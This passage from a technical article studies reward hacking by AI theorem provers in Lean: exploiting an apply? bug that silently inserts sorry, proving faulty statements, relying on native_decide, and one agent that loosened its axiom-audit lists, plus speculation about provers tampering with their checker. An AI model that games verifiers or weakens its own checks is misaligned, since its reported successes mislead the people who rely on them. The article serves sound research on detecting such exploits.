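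The prover need not have understood the bug to do any of this. As GasStationManager explained in the thread Rute started, a model trained by reinforcement learning will use any exploit it finds through exploration, because the resulting proofs are correct by the only measure it has.

### Valid proofs of faulty problems

A prover can also collect an undeserved reward without any bug in Lean. The revised DeepSeek paper includes a CombiBench problem, `imosl_2011_c6`, whose formal version had contradictory hypotheses. The prover derived the conclusion from the contradiction. This theorem works the same way:

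```lean
theorem from_nothing (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = 7 := by
  omega
```

No natural number is below 0, so the theorem never applies. `omega`, a tactic for integer arithmetic, finds the contradiction, and the proof is valid. Every check in the table above would accept it, as would comparator, because the mistake is in the challenge. Only someone who examines the statement can catch the mistake, perhaps with the help of a prover that tries to derive `False` from the hypotheses.

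Rute recalled a similar case in an earlier project, Graph2Tac, where the prover found an axiom asserting `False` that the researchers had neglected to check for. An axiom audit catches that kind of mistake, but not contradictory hypotheses.

### Catching exploits during training

Like Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GasStationManager advised laboratories to build strict checking into training, arguing that slower training is better than fixing an exploit late. GasStationManager added that the `apply?` exploit would have been caught by a careful axiom audit, "but the next one might not be".

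Xu noted that a prover could in theory also use Lean code to tamper with the program that checks it. Zhu considered this very unlikely because such behaviour wouldn't appear in the training data. Alex Meiburg disagreed with that reasoning, arguing that a general language model has certainly seen Lean code that interacts with the operating system. Meiburg suggested that the model might first do this harmlessly, by calling Python to calculate a large number. If that were rewarded, training could reinforce such calls, and the model could later use one to "fix" a failing test. Meiburg didn't think anyone needed to worry about this until someone saw a prover make such a call.

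Developers have since begun to design training to prevent reward hacking. Training for LongCat-Flash-Prover, an open-weight prover from 2026, includes checks that the theorem is consistent with the one assigned and that the code is legal. The prover solves 97.1% of the miniF2F test problems with 72 attempts each, and 41.5% of PutnamBench with at most 220. These scores measure the whole system, so they don't show how much the checks contributed.

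The DeepSeek exploit left the theorem's statement unchanged in the source text, so comparing that text with the original problem would not have caught it. The comparison has to use the theorem that Lean stored. A legality check that scans the source could have stopped the exploit by forbidding `apply?`, but only if its developers already knew that `apply?` was dangerous.

Planting false theorems among the training problems could expose exploits that nobody has thought of. The team would first prove the negation of each planted theorem with a strict checker, to be sure the theorem is false. If the training pipeline then accepted a proof of the theorem, the pipeline would have to be flawed, and the team could stop and read the proof. The prover should get no reward for that proof.

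The alarm works only if the prover tries its exploit on a planted theorem. Suppose it does so in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, independently each time. Over $N$ attempts at false theorems, the chance of at least one alarm is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

With 100 false theorems, 32 attempts at each and an exploit in one attempt per thousand, the chance of seeing at least one exploit is about 96%. The real chance could be much lower, because exploits often depend on the subject. `Cardinal.toNat` comes up naturally in problems about counting, and a set of false inequalities might never lead the prover to use it. Contradictory hypotheses in one CombiBench problem wouldn't show up in attempts at any other theorem. The attempts also take computation, and the prover learns nothing from them when the checker works properly.

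## Audits of published machine proofs

A few Lean users discovered DeepSeek's faulty proofs by chance, when they tried the model and read its output. An audit runs the same check on every proof in a collection, so it can also show how common a problem is. Two audits from 2026 cover some of the best-known open provers. One found a handful of proofs that rely on compiled code, and the other found dozens of accepted files that prove nothing.

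### Eleven exceptions among 635 proofs

*ProofGate* covers 635 proofs that two teams had released for miniF2F problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 generated 438, for both halves of the benchmark, and Kimina-Prover-72B generated 197, all for the test half. The auditors checked each prover's proofs against the version of Mathlib that the prover had used. They then inspected the axioms each proof depends on, applying a strict standard that excludes the axioms for compiled code and a wider one that allows them.

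| Prover | Released proofs | Pass the wider standard | Pass the strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 438 | 438 | 438 |
| Kimina-Prover-72B | 197 | 197 | 186 |

None of the 635 proofs contained a `sorry` or an invented axiom. The 11 that failed the strict standard are exactly the ones that use `native_decide`.

A strict checker would reject eleven proofs, or 5.6% of Kimina's release. If the release has one proof per problem, rejecting them would lower its coverage of the 244 test problems from 80.7% to 76.2%. The ban's true effect is probably smaller, since Kimina might have found other proofs of some of these problems if its checker had rejected the first ones.

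In May 2025, GasStationManager ran SafeVerify on Kimina's published miniF2F solutions and found that 11 used `native_decide`, while all the others passed. An audit a year later, using different software, also found 11, so a counting error is unlikely.

GasStationManager then asked OpenAI's o3 what one of the 11 proofs computed, and the answer was the number of elements in a small set. An invented example of the same kind counts the multiples of 7 below 50:

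```lean
import Mathlib

theorem small_count :
    (Finset.filter (fun n => 7 ∣ n) (Finset.range 50)).card = 8 := by
  native_decide
```

This theorem could be false only if Lean's compiled code made a mistake dividing numbers below 50 or counting to 8. One proof is a small sample, but GasStationManager later reported that AI provers tend to use the tactic for small calculations, such as the base case of an induction.

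*ProofGate* also compared the formal statements with the original English problems using SBERT, a language model that turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can measure their similarity. By this measure, 15.2% of the statements behind DeepSeek's test proofs didn't match their problems. Human experts in an earlier project, ReForm, found a rate within 1.2 percentage points of this. The agreement is encouraging, but the two methods may have flagged different problems. If the figure is even roughly right, faulty statements affect miniF2F scores more than `native_decide` does.

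Faulty statements don't always help the prover, though. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested a DeepSeek model and a Kimina model on 20 problems with proven defects. Neither solved any, because the statements were unprovable. After the researchers corrected the statements, DeepSeek's model solved three and Kimina's solved two. The researchers' automatic check for unsound axioms produced 199 findings in ProverBench, a 325-problem set that DeepSeek released with its prover, and none in the other four benchmarks they examined. *ProofGate*'s perfect result for DeepSeek covers only miniF2F, so it doesn't show whether any proof exploited those axioms.

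### Compiled code in Aristotle's olympiad proofs

*Aristotle* describes Harmonic's solutions to five of the six 2025 olympiad problems as formally verified. Four of the five are Lean proofs, and the fifth is the geometry problem. When Harmonic published the files in July 2025, Lean users began examining them in a thread that Meiburg (2025), in *Harmonic*, had opened. Martin Dvořák soon noticed that the proof of problem 3 and both of Aristotle's proofs of problem 4 depended on the axiom behind `native_decide`. Meiburg, who had worked on Aristotle, later listed every use:

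| Proof | Uses of `native_decide` | What they compute |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 3 | 1 | The exponent of 2 in 8 |
| Problem 4, first proof | 4 | The size of the set {1, 2, 3}, and three results that involve sorting a finite set |
| Problem 4, second proof | 11 | Ten exponents of a prime in a number, and one prime factorisation |

The calculation in problem 3 is this one:

```lean
import Mathlib

example : padicValNat 2 8 = 3 := by native_decide
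```

`padicValNat 2 8` is the largest exponent $k$ for which $2^k$ divides 8. The answer is easy to check by hand, but `decide` can't check it, even in its kernel variant. Mathlib defines the function through a search that uses well-founded recursion, and the kernel gets stuck evaluating it. The sorting function has the same problem. Of the 16 uses, only the one about {1, 2, 3} can easily be replaced with `decide`. Each of the others needs an argument, which GasStationManager's coding agent eventually found.

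Kim Morrison reviewed the uses by hand and thought they were correct, but found two of them "scary". When the compiled code ran, it reported trying to read a list element that didn't exist. Lean then substituted a default value, and the proof relied on that value. Bhavik Mehta traced the errors to Harmonic's formal statement of the problem, which read list elements with an operation that returns a default when the requested element is missing. Lean's logic uses the same default, so the result is true. Still, a reviewer had to work this out, and formal proof should make that sort of work unnecessary.

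Joseph Myers, an olympiad coordinator who formalises competition problems, concluded that such proofs shouldn't count as formally verified. He argued that if a person has to review the proof itself, it has the status of an informal solution. By that standard, Harmonic had released formally verified solutions only to problems 1 and 5. Niels Voss was more lenient and would have accepted the original proofs if they still worked with `decide` swapped in, but most of them don't.

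Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, answered that the company could turn `native_decide` off for any run "with little reduction in performance", but gave no figures. If he is right, the 16 uses are little evidence of what Aristotle can prove without the tactic.

Mehta also found two problems unrelated to axioms. The theorem statements in Harmonic's statement files didn't match those in its solution files, and the project's main file didn't import the solutions. The standard build command would therefore have finished without checking any of the solutions. Dvořák reported that everything built on his computer, so the proofs were not broken. But an auditor has to confirm that Lean compiled the relevant theorems before drawing conclusions from a successful build.

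### CombiBench's published solutions

CombiBench's appendix contains the two Gemini proofs by `native_decide` described earlier. According to Justin Asher, Rute had also pointed out the tactic in CombiBench solutions. Asher thought it was fairly common in Kimina's models. The tactic is tempting in combinatorics because many of the problems amount to counting a finite set.

The published solutions are too few to give a rate. Liu and colleagues report that Kimina-Prover Preview solved seven of the benchmark's 100 problems. In the discussion they started when they released the benchmark, Junqi Liu explained that the paper left out two of the seven solutions because each of those two problems followed from a single library theorem.

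Myers had a different reason for requesting all of the solutions. He and others had found so many mistakes in the benchmark's statements that he believed nearly all the statements were wrong, and a prover's solution is a good way to find such mistakes. One problem, from the 2000 USA Mathematical Olympiad, is to find how many squares of a large board one must choose to guarantee that three of their centres form a right triangle. Rute read the formal version as defining the answer as the size of the smallest set that contains a right triangle, which is 3. A prover could give a correct proof of that answer without forbidden axioms, and anyone who read it would see that the formal statement was wrong.

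### Fresh proofs from DeepSeek's small model

Developers choose which proofs to release, but anyone can generate new ones from a public model. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) generated proofs with three small public provers while testing a new search method. One of the three was DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which had produced the faulty appendix proofs.

They compared two ways of spending a fixed number of attempts. In whole-proof sampling, the prover writes 32 or 128 complete proofs independently. In tree search, the model first plans the proof in ordinary English. Each of four rounds extends one promising plan with four possible next steps, and the prover writes $S$ complete proofs for each step. The total number of attempts is

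$$4 \times 4 \times S,$$

so $S$ is 2 for a budget of 32 and 8 for a budget of 128. Each step then gets a score

$$r = r_c + \frac{s}{S},$$

where $r_c$ is the model's own rating of the step, from 0 to 1, and $s$ is the number of its proofs that passed Lean. Later rounds favour plans with high scores, while still giving some attention to those that the search has rarely tried.

A proof passed if it compiled and a scan found no `sorry`. Afterwards, the researchers added `#print axioms` to every successful proof, whether or not it looked suspicious, and compiled it again. They removed any proof that depended on `sorryAx`. These are the results on the 659 problems of PutnamBench:

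| Model | Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Removed | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Whole-proof sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Whole-proof sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Whole-proof sampling | 32 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
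| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Whole-proof sampling | 128 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Tree search | 32 | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Tree search | 128 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

With tree search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek's model loses to Goedel's by 25 problems to 36 after the audit, whereas the unaudited counts put it ahead by 44 to 36. Extra attempts also help less than the unaudited counts suggest. For whole-proof sampling with DeepSeek's model, going from 32 attempts to 128 adds only one real solution, compared with five before the audit.

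The audit found no `sorryAx` in any successful proof by Goedel's model or by the third prover, Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B. Kimina's result is weaker evidence than Goedel's, because DeepSeek's model produced false successes with `sorryAx` only on PutnamBench, and the paper gives no PutnamBench scores for Kimina.

One of the removed proofs is for problem B5 from the 1997 Putnam competition. It concerns towers of powers of 2:

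$$t_1 = 2, \qquad t_n = 2^{t_{n-1}}.$$

The task is to prove that $t_n$ and $t_{n-1}$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$, for every $n \ge 2$. For $n = 3$, the two numbers are 16 and 4, which both leave remainder 1.

DeepSeek's model wrote what looks like a normal proof by induction. It checked the case $n = 2$, claimed that each case implies the next, and put the two parts together. But knowing the remainders modulo $k$ doesn't directly give the remainders modulo $k + 1$, so the second part contains nearly all the difficulty. The model tried to prove it with a series of general-purpose tactics that ends like this:

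```lean
(try { simp_all [tetration, Nat.pow_succ, Nat.ModEq] <;> omega }) <;>
(try { apply? })
```

`try` runs a tactic and continues even if it fails. After all the other tactics had failed, `apply?` filled the hole with a `sorry`. The axiom audit listed `sorryAx` along with the three standard axioms, and the proof stopped compiling once the researchers deleted `apply?`.

Vamshi and Yang attribute the false successes to the bug that DeepSeek documented in Lean 4.9.0. They ran Lean 4.15.0 and confirmed that proofs with the same `apply?` pattern still produced theorems that depended on `sorryAx`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues place the bug in versions before 4.20.0.

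The audited counts aren't comparable with published scores because the researchers gave every model the same prompt and used a newer version of Lean than the provers' developers had. They cite an earlier measurement in which a larger Goedel model's miniF2F score fell from 90% to 80% when only the Lean and Mathlib versions changed.

### Does tree search encourage the exploit?

Tree search produced more than twice as many false successes as whole-proof sampling. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the search might draw more exploits out of a model already prone to them, rather than create that tendency. DeepSeek's model already wrote such proofs when it sampled them independently. The search also doesn't retrain the model, and it led to no `sorryAx` proofs from the other two provers.

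The proportions mostly support them. Tree search also found more real proofs, so the fairest comparison is the share of apparent successes that were false:

| Attempts per problem | Whole-proof sampling | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 of 13 (31%) | 11 of 27 (41%) |
| 128 | 8 of 18 (44%) | 19 of 44 (43%) |

At 128 attempts the shares are nearly equal. The difference at 32 could easily be due to chance, because the numbers are small and each PutnamBench result comes from a single run.

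The search may still favor false proofs. When an `apply?` proof passes the scan, it raises $s$ in the formula above, and the search then makes more attempts on the plan that led to it. This works like a reward in training, except that its effect ends with the problem. One could test this by running the axiom audit inside the search, so that false proofs do not raise $s$, and checking whether their share falls.

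The false successes were also limited to PutnamBench. On a set of 200 advanced physics problems, DeepSeek's model wrote exploit-like code for only one problem, and none of those attempts compiled. An exploit of this kind still needs a plausible proof around it in which every other line compiles, and Vamshi and Yang think the model knows too little about formal physics to write one.

### Two very different rejections

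A strict checker rejects both Kimina's 11 proofs and DeepSeek's `apply?` proofs, so both would receive 0 under a reward of 1 or 0, but they fail for different reasons. Each of Kimina's 11 is a complete argument that uses compiled code for some of the arithmetic. The theorems are almost certainly true, and anyone who trusts Lean's compiler on those calculations has good reason to accept them. To pass the strict checker, each proof would need one or a few small calculations replaced.

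A proof that depends on `sorryAx` gives no reason to believe its theorem. We know the result in the Putnam problem above is true only because mathematicians have proved it elsewhere. Deleting the `apply?` leaves the proof without its main idea, and supplying that idea means solving the problem.

An evaluation that reports only one pass rate hides this difference. *ProofGate*'s two standards preserve it, since the 11 proofs pass the wider one and a proof with `sorryAx` would fail both. Vamshi and Yang removed only proofs with `sorryAx`, so their audited counts still include any proofs by `native_decide`. However, the wider standard would also pass a proof that exploits a mismatch in compiled code to derive `False`, so the case for accepting Kimina's 11 depends on what they compute as well as on which axioms they use.

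### Proofs that outsiders never see

DeepSeek had already removed the faulty `apply?` proof from the archive that received a perfect result in *ProofGate*. The current files contain no sign that the proof existed.

Goedel-Prover-V2's developers released even less. *ProofGate* found that the "released proofs" for miniF2F were the benchmark's statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs, so nobody outside the project can audit the proofs behind the published miniF2F score. Vamshi and Yang's clean result for the 8-billion-parameter version is reassuring, but it covers new proofs generated under different conditions.

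Even a complete release usually contains only the successful proofs. A prover may have made hundreds of attempts at a problem, and the developers may have published the shortest success or the first. The 11 Kimina proofs therefore can't show how often the model used `native_decide` in training, how often the tactic failed, or whether its use increased during training. The same is true of `apply?`.

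*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how AI agents formalised a long proof from quantum complexity theory. Each build ran an axiom audit on the main theorems and stopped if it found an axiom that wasn't on a list of expected ones. At one point, an agent loosened two of these lists while a helper lemma still depended on `sorryAx`. Another audit detected the change 14 minutes later, and a new commit restored the lists and proved the lemma. This was the only such incident in the project's recorded history, and it left no trace in the finished theorem.

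## How the bans change what a prover learns

A prover's published proofs don't show which habits it learned from its reward. A ban changes which proofs earn the reward, and one can calculate its direct effect for a single problem.

### One problem under two rules

Suppose a prover writes eight proofs of the same theorem. Two pass the kernel alone, three are valid but need `native_decide`, and three fail. With the ban, two proofs earn 1 and six earn 0, which gives GRPO this average and standard deviation:

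$$\bar r = 0.25, \qquad \sigma_r = \sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433.$$

Without it, five proofs earn 1, so the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.484. These are the resulting scores:

| Proofs | Score with the ban | Score without the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Two that pass the kernel alone | +1.73 | +0.77 |
| Three that need `native_decide` | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| Three that fail | −0.58 | −1.29 |

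The ban more than doubles how strongly the update reinforces each kernel proof, and it cuts the penalty for real failures by more than half. It also gives the three native proofs the same score as the failures, so the update does not reflect that they were sound apart from one forbidden step.

Without the ban, all five accepted proofs earn the same reward, so training reinforces whichever approach succeeds most often. Suppose the prover uses `native_decide` in half its attempts at a problem and succeeds in 60% of them, while its other attempts succeed 20% of the time. The average reward over many attempts is 0.4. Attempts with `native_decide` then score +0.41 on average and the others −0.41, so training moves the prover away from kernel proofs, even though every correct one earns full reward. With the ban, the average reward is 0.1, and the average scores become −0.33 for attempts with `native_decide`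 and +0.33 for the others.

Banning `native_decide` can make a problem more useful for training. Suppose the kernel alone can check two of eight proofs, and the other six use `native_decide`. Without the ban, all eight earn a reward of 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. With the ban, the two kernel-checked proofs get an advantage of +1.73.

But a high score doesn't guarantee that a rare proof becomes more common. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained an earlier DeepSeek prover with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, sampling 32 proofs of each. Training usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but almost never of the least likely ones. The trained model solved more theorems than the original when each had up to 16 attempts, but fewer when each had hundreds.

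As a remedy, He and colleagues reduced the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter, with the largest cuts for the proofs the model was most likely to write. This change, together with extra update steps and a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, raised the number of training theorems solved from 7,860 to 8,065. A prover that rarely writes kernel proofs might need a similar correction for a ban to have its full effect.

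### Problems that stop teaching

The ban hurts training most when only the native proofs succeed. If three of eight proofs use `native_decide` and the other five fail, the native proofs score +1.29 without the ban, but with it all eight score 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

Missing training signal is already a common complaint about GRPO in theorem proving. *GDEPO* (2026) points out that when the reward is 1 or 0, batches with many hard problems often produce no signal, so the attempts on those problems are wasted. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked two versions of GRPO through training and found that the share of problems with no correct attempt correlated strongly with worse performance (r = −0.86). This doesn't show that the missing signal hurt performance, because a weaker model also fails more problems.

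A ban also affects which problems are used for training. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) had their model attempt each candidate problem eight times and kept those it solved one to four times. If a prover solves a counting problem six times, four of them with `native_decide`, the problem is too easy to include unless the tactic is banned, in which case only two solutions count and it qualifies. A problem solved only with `native_decide` drops out under the ban. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) instead keeps unsolved problems for later rounds, when a stronger version of the prover might find a kernel proof.

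Partial credit could preserve some of the signal. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* scores individual tactics as well as whole proofs. In a failed proof, it gives one score, $d_1$, to the tactics before the first error and another, $d_2$, to the tactics from the error onwards. These scores don't depend on any attempt succeeding, so they remain when the usual GRPO score is zero for the whole group. On one base model, the method raised the miniF2F score from 55.9% to 57.1% with 32 attempts per problem.

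That system rewards any tactic that works, and `native_decide` causes no error in Lean. If an axiom audit rejected the finished proof, every tactic in it would receive $d_1$, including the forbidden one. To single out the forbidden tactic, the checker would have to treat `native_decide` as the first error. The steps that prepared the calculation would then keep their credit, and the prover would learn where its proof went wrong.

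Nobody seems to have measured how much signal a ban on `native_decide` removes. The nearest controlled experiment changes a time limit instead. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter prover for one pass through the same training problems. One copy earned its reward if Lean accepted the proof within 60 seconds, and another had a limit of 13 seconds. A third used a hybrid reward, with Lean judging about 43% of the attempts and a trained evaluator judging the rest. These are the results on all 488 miniF2F problems:

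| Reward | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Lean, 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 59.8% | 69.7% |
| Hybrid | 62.2% | 72.4% |

The shorter limit lowered the solve rate by 2.6 percentage points with one attempt. With 32 attempts, it lowered the rate by 1.6 points, which is not much larger than the variation between measurements. Before training, the prover had solved 72.8% of problems within 32 attempts, so both Lean-only rewards narrowed the range of problems it could solve, and the stricter one narrowed it more.

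This suggests that a reward that rejects more valid proofs can produce a weaker prover. But a time limit rejects slow proofs, while a ban on `native_decide` rejects many fast ones. The two rules also interact, since the ban can move a calculation into the kernel, where it may exceed the time limit.

### Accepted proofs as training data

Expert iteration adds only accepted proofs to the training data, so a ban on `native_decide` just keeps out more examples of it. Unlike GRPO, expert iteration never pushes the prover away from the banned tactic.

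Small differences in success can still build up over several rounds. Let $q$ be the share of attempts that use `native_decide`, and let $s_N$ and $s_K$ be the success rates with and without it. If the next version copies the mix of styles in the accepted proofs, its share $q'$ satisfies

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q} \cdot \frac{s_N}{s_K}.$$

Suppose 10% of attempts use the tactic at first, and these succeed three times as often as the others. Without the ban, the share rises to 25% after one round, 50% after two and 75% after three. With the ban, none of the new examples use the tactic. Real training data also contains older proofs, which would slow the change in both cases.

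In each round, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* attempts only the problems that earlier rounds left unsolved. Under such a scheme, if the prover finds a native proof first and it is accepted, the problem isn't attempted again and the prover never searches for a kernel proof of it. If native proofs are banned, the problem stays in the set of unsolved problems until the prover finds a kernel proof.

Many teams also choose among the accepted proofs. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* keeps one attempt per problem for its initial training data, preferring shorter attempts and those with fewer tool calls. *NanoProof* (2026) prunes redundant tactics from proofs before adding them to its training data. Where the rules allow `native_decide`, such preferences would tend to favour it, since one line can replace a long argument.

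There is some evidence that these choices affect performance. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a model twice on the same problems, once with a prover's original proofs and once with shortened versions, all of them correct. The shortening cut the average proof from 147 tokens (small units of text) to 85, and the model trained on the shorter proofs scored about 2% better on miniF2F.

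Data from an automatic search can also reflect the order in which the search tried tactics. *LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026) presents a tool that replaces steps in finished proofs with shorter ones. The tool tries tactics from a fixed menu, with `rfl` first and `decide` seventh, and stops at the first that works. A model trained to pick the successful tactic scored 100%, but so did a rule that ignored the mathematics and chose whichever candidate came last in the menu order.

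When the tool tried every tactic on its menu at each step, at least two worked at 55–74% of the places where it found a replacement. The menu didn't include `native_decide`, but the result suggests that a step that one automatic tactic can prove can often be proved by another. A search that tried `native_decide` before `decide` would fill its training data with native proofs that had easy kernel alternatives. Banning `native_decide` would leave almost all of those steps provable.

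### Early and late bans

If a team adds the ban late, the prover may already have the habit. Suppose a kernel proof of some problem succeeds in 20% of the attempts that try for one. A prover that uses `native_decide` in only 10% of its attempts has a 0.18 chance of an acceptable proof each time. If it uses the tactic in 90% of its attempts, the chance is 0.02. The probability that a group of eight contains at least one success is then

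$$1 - 0.82^8 \approx 0.80 \quad\text{or}\quad 1 - 0.98^8 \approx 0.15.$$

The prover with the weaker habit gets a signal from this problem 80% of the time, and the prover with the stronger habit about 15% of the time. When no proof succeeds, GRPO doesn't push down the native proofs either, because they score no worse than the rest of the group. The habit therefore lasts longest on the problems where it is strongest. Larger groups help, since 32 attempts would raise the 15% to about 48%. A team could also return to a checkpoint from before the habit formed, or give the forbidden tactic a negative reward so that it scores below an ordinary failure.

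An early ban avoids this problem but makes the start of training harder. If `native_decide` were allowed, a weak prover could earn rewards for setting up a calculation correctly before it learned to carry out the rest in the kernel. It is unclear whether this would help more than the habit hurts, and the answer probably depends on how many training problems reduce to a finite check.

An early ban also has to cover the examples a model sees before reinforcement learning begins. Ji and colleagues started from provers by the Kimina and DeepSeek teams and prepared their first training examples partly from those provers' proofs. The smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned from attempts the larger model made during its own reinforcement learning. A new prover can learn a tactic from another prover's proofs even if its own reward has always rejected that tactic.

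*LongCat-Flash-Prover* reports repairing the reward during training and resuming from step 80. The repair addressed proofs that cheated, so it provides little evidence about how quickly a prover gives up a tactic that produces valid proofs.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* reports another repair, in Dafny, a language that checks programs against written specifications. In the first run, the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had learned to exploit weak specifications. A second run, without the flawed tasks, raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The difference between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure the effect of closing the loophole, because the second run also used different tasks and let the model revise its work after seeing the verifier's messages. Still, the first run shows that much of a rising reward can come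 from behaviour the developers don't want.

### Rewards for the choice of tactic

A team can also influence style without forbidding anything, by paying more for some correct proofs than for others. Ji and colleagues tested three such bonuses on a 7-billion-parameter Kimina model. They trained it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses only groups with both successes and failures. Each bonus applied only to successful proofs:

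- **Tactic count** depends on the number of tactics in the proof.
- **Automation** is the average "power" of the tactics, from a table the researchers wrote. Tactics such as `ring`, `simp` and `linarith`, which can replace many manual steps, count as powerful.
- **State change** measures how many open goals a tactic closes. If there are $g$ goals before the tactic and $g'$ after it, the score is $\max(0,\, 1 - g'/g)$.

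| Training | miniF2F test score, 32 attempts | Problems solved, of 244 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 63.1% | 154 |
| Success-or-failure reward alone | 68.4% | 167 |
| With tactic count | 69.2% | 169 |
| With automation | 68.0% | 166 |
| With state change | 67.2% | 164 |

The three bonuses changed the result by two, one and three problems. Differences this small could easily come from chance, and the researchers concluded that the simple reward was enough.

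Even the gain from 63.1% to 68.4% is only partly due to the reward. The trained model can read Lean's error messages and revise its proof once. Its first attempts alone scored 64.7%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward but without this feedback reached 65.5%.

The tactic-count result is also hard to interpret. Ji and colleagues say that fewer tactics often mean a more elegant proof, but their printed formula adds the number of tactics to the reward. Taken literally, with a base reward of 1, a one-tactic proof would get a reward of 2 and a twelve-tactic proof would get 13. Either the formula has the wrong sign or the best of the three results came from encouraging longer proofs. They report benchmark scores but not which tactics the models used afterwards, so we can't tell whether any bonus changed the style of the proofs.

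The other two bonuses would tend to work against a ban on `native_decide`. A one-line `native_decide` proof closes its only goal, which earns the maximum state-change score of 1. If the table rated the tactic as powerful, the proof would also have a high automation score, because no simple steps would lower the average.

DeepSeek tried to reward structure directly. Early in training, its provers' proofs often left out lemmas from the natural-language plan. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* therefore added a reward that penalized final proofs that left out any planned `have` statements, which state intermediate results. The paper reports better accuracy, especially on theorems that need several steps, but gives no figures for this reward alone. A prover can still prove a required lemma by brute force, so the reward affects a proof's outline more than its methods.

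In *Towards Large Formal Reasoning Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Li reported that the Kimina model had come to write structured, human-like proofs with many `have` statements. The team's plans for improving the model included a filter for proofs that rely too heavily on high-level tactics. This filter would address the quality of proofs, whereas a ban on `native_decide` addresses trust in compiled code.

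### The style of trained provers

The clearest measured feature of these provers is the excessive length of their proofs. In a study by Gu and colleagues, Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs averaged 334 tokens on 194 miniF2F problems and 1,468 tokens on 75 PutnamBench problems. Their own model, trained to shorten proofs, cut the average proof by 87.9% on miniF2F and 57.2% on PutnamBench. Seed-Prover's proof of the first problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad ran to 4,357 lines and had 16 times as many characters as the informal proof.

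Gu and colleagues attribute unnecessary steps in proofs to the reward, which depends only on correctness. A proof with 50 useless lines earns the same reward as one without them. A prover can even benefit from including extra tactics, since one of them might close a goal that the others miss.

Bourigault used the same automatic tool on several sources, and the share of tokens it could remove in its standard run varied greatly:

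| Source | Tokens removed |
|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, miniF2F | 19.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, PutnamBench | 6.1% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, Putnam 2025 | 2.6% |
| AxiomProver, Putnam 2025 | 1.3% |
| *Aristotle*, 2025 olympiad | 0.3–0.5% |
| Mathlib (human authors) | 0.27% |

About half of the edits deleted unused or unreachable material, and nearly all the rest replaced one tactic with another. The figure for *Aristotle* is low even though its olympiad proofs contain the 16 uses of `native_decide` described earlier, so a prover can write concise proofs and still depend on compiled code. The table can't be used to rank training methods because both the problems and the provers differ between rows.

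Trained provers also rely on a few powerful tactics. *FormalMATH* (2025), a benchmark paper that examined errors by five provers, found that they relied too much on `linarith` and `nlinarith`, which look for contradictions among inequalities. In one failed proof, the prover applied `nlinarith` to a sum of fractions without first clearing the denominators. Since these are failed attempts, they show which tactics the provers try, but not what their accepted proofs look like.

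*Eureka* (2026) compared the steps its proof-search system tried with the steps in accepted proofs. The shares of `norm_num`, `ring`, `push_cast` and `nlinarith` in accepted proofs were 0.6 to 0.7 times their shares of the steps tried. For `obtain`, which unpacks a hypothesis, the ratio was 1.5. Keeping only proofs that Lean accepts may therefore favour structural steps somewhat, even without a ban. But the same pattern would appear if the system tried `norm_num` many times on one goal before something worked.

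The subject of a proof affects the choice of tactics at least as much as the prover's training does. In *Eureka*, proofs about mathematics used `nlinarith`, `norm_num`, `linarith` and `ring` 3 to 4.5 times as often as proofs about code. *AutoSpec* (2026) found that goal-splitting tactics made up 27.6% of the tactics in its proofs about programs, compared with 11.8% in GPT-6 Astra's formalisation of results on fluid equations. Comparisons of provers under different rules therefore need to use the same problems.

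Counts of `decide` and `rfl` would be more useful here, since these tactics can directly replace `native_decide` in a calculation. If use of `native_decide` fell and use of `decide` rose by the same amount, that would mean the prover had kept its method and changed only how Lean evaluates it.

### Where the brute force goes

A ban removes one way to check many cases. The following proofs of related facts show what remains.

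```lean
import Mathlib

theorem by_compiled_code : ∀ n < 20, n ^ 2 % 4 ≠ 2 := by
  native_decide

theorem by_kernel : ∀ n < 20, n ^ 2 % 4 ≠ 2 := by
  decide +kernel

theorem by_cases_on_n (n : ℕ) (h : n < 20) : n ^ 2 % 4 ≠ 2 := by
  interval_cases n <;> norm_num

theorem by_remainders (n : ℕ) : n ^ 2 % 4 ≠ 2 := by
  have h : n % 4 = 0 ∨ n % 4 = 1 ∨ n % 4 = 2 ∨ n % 4 = 3 := by
    omega
  rcases h with h | h | h | h <;> simp [Nat.pow_mod, h]
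```

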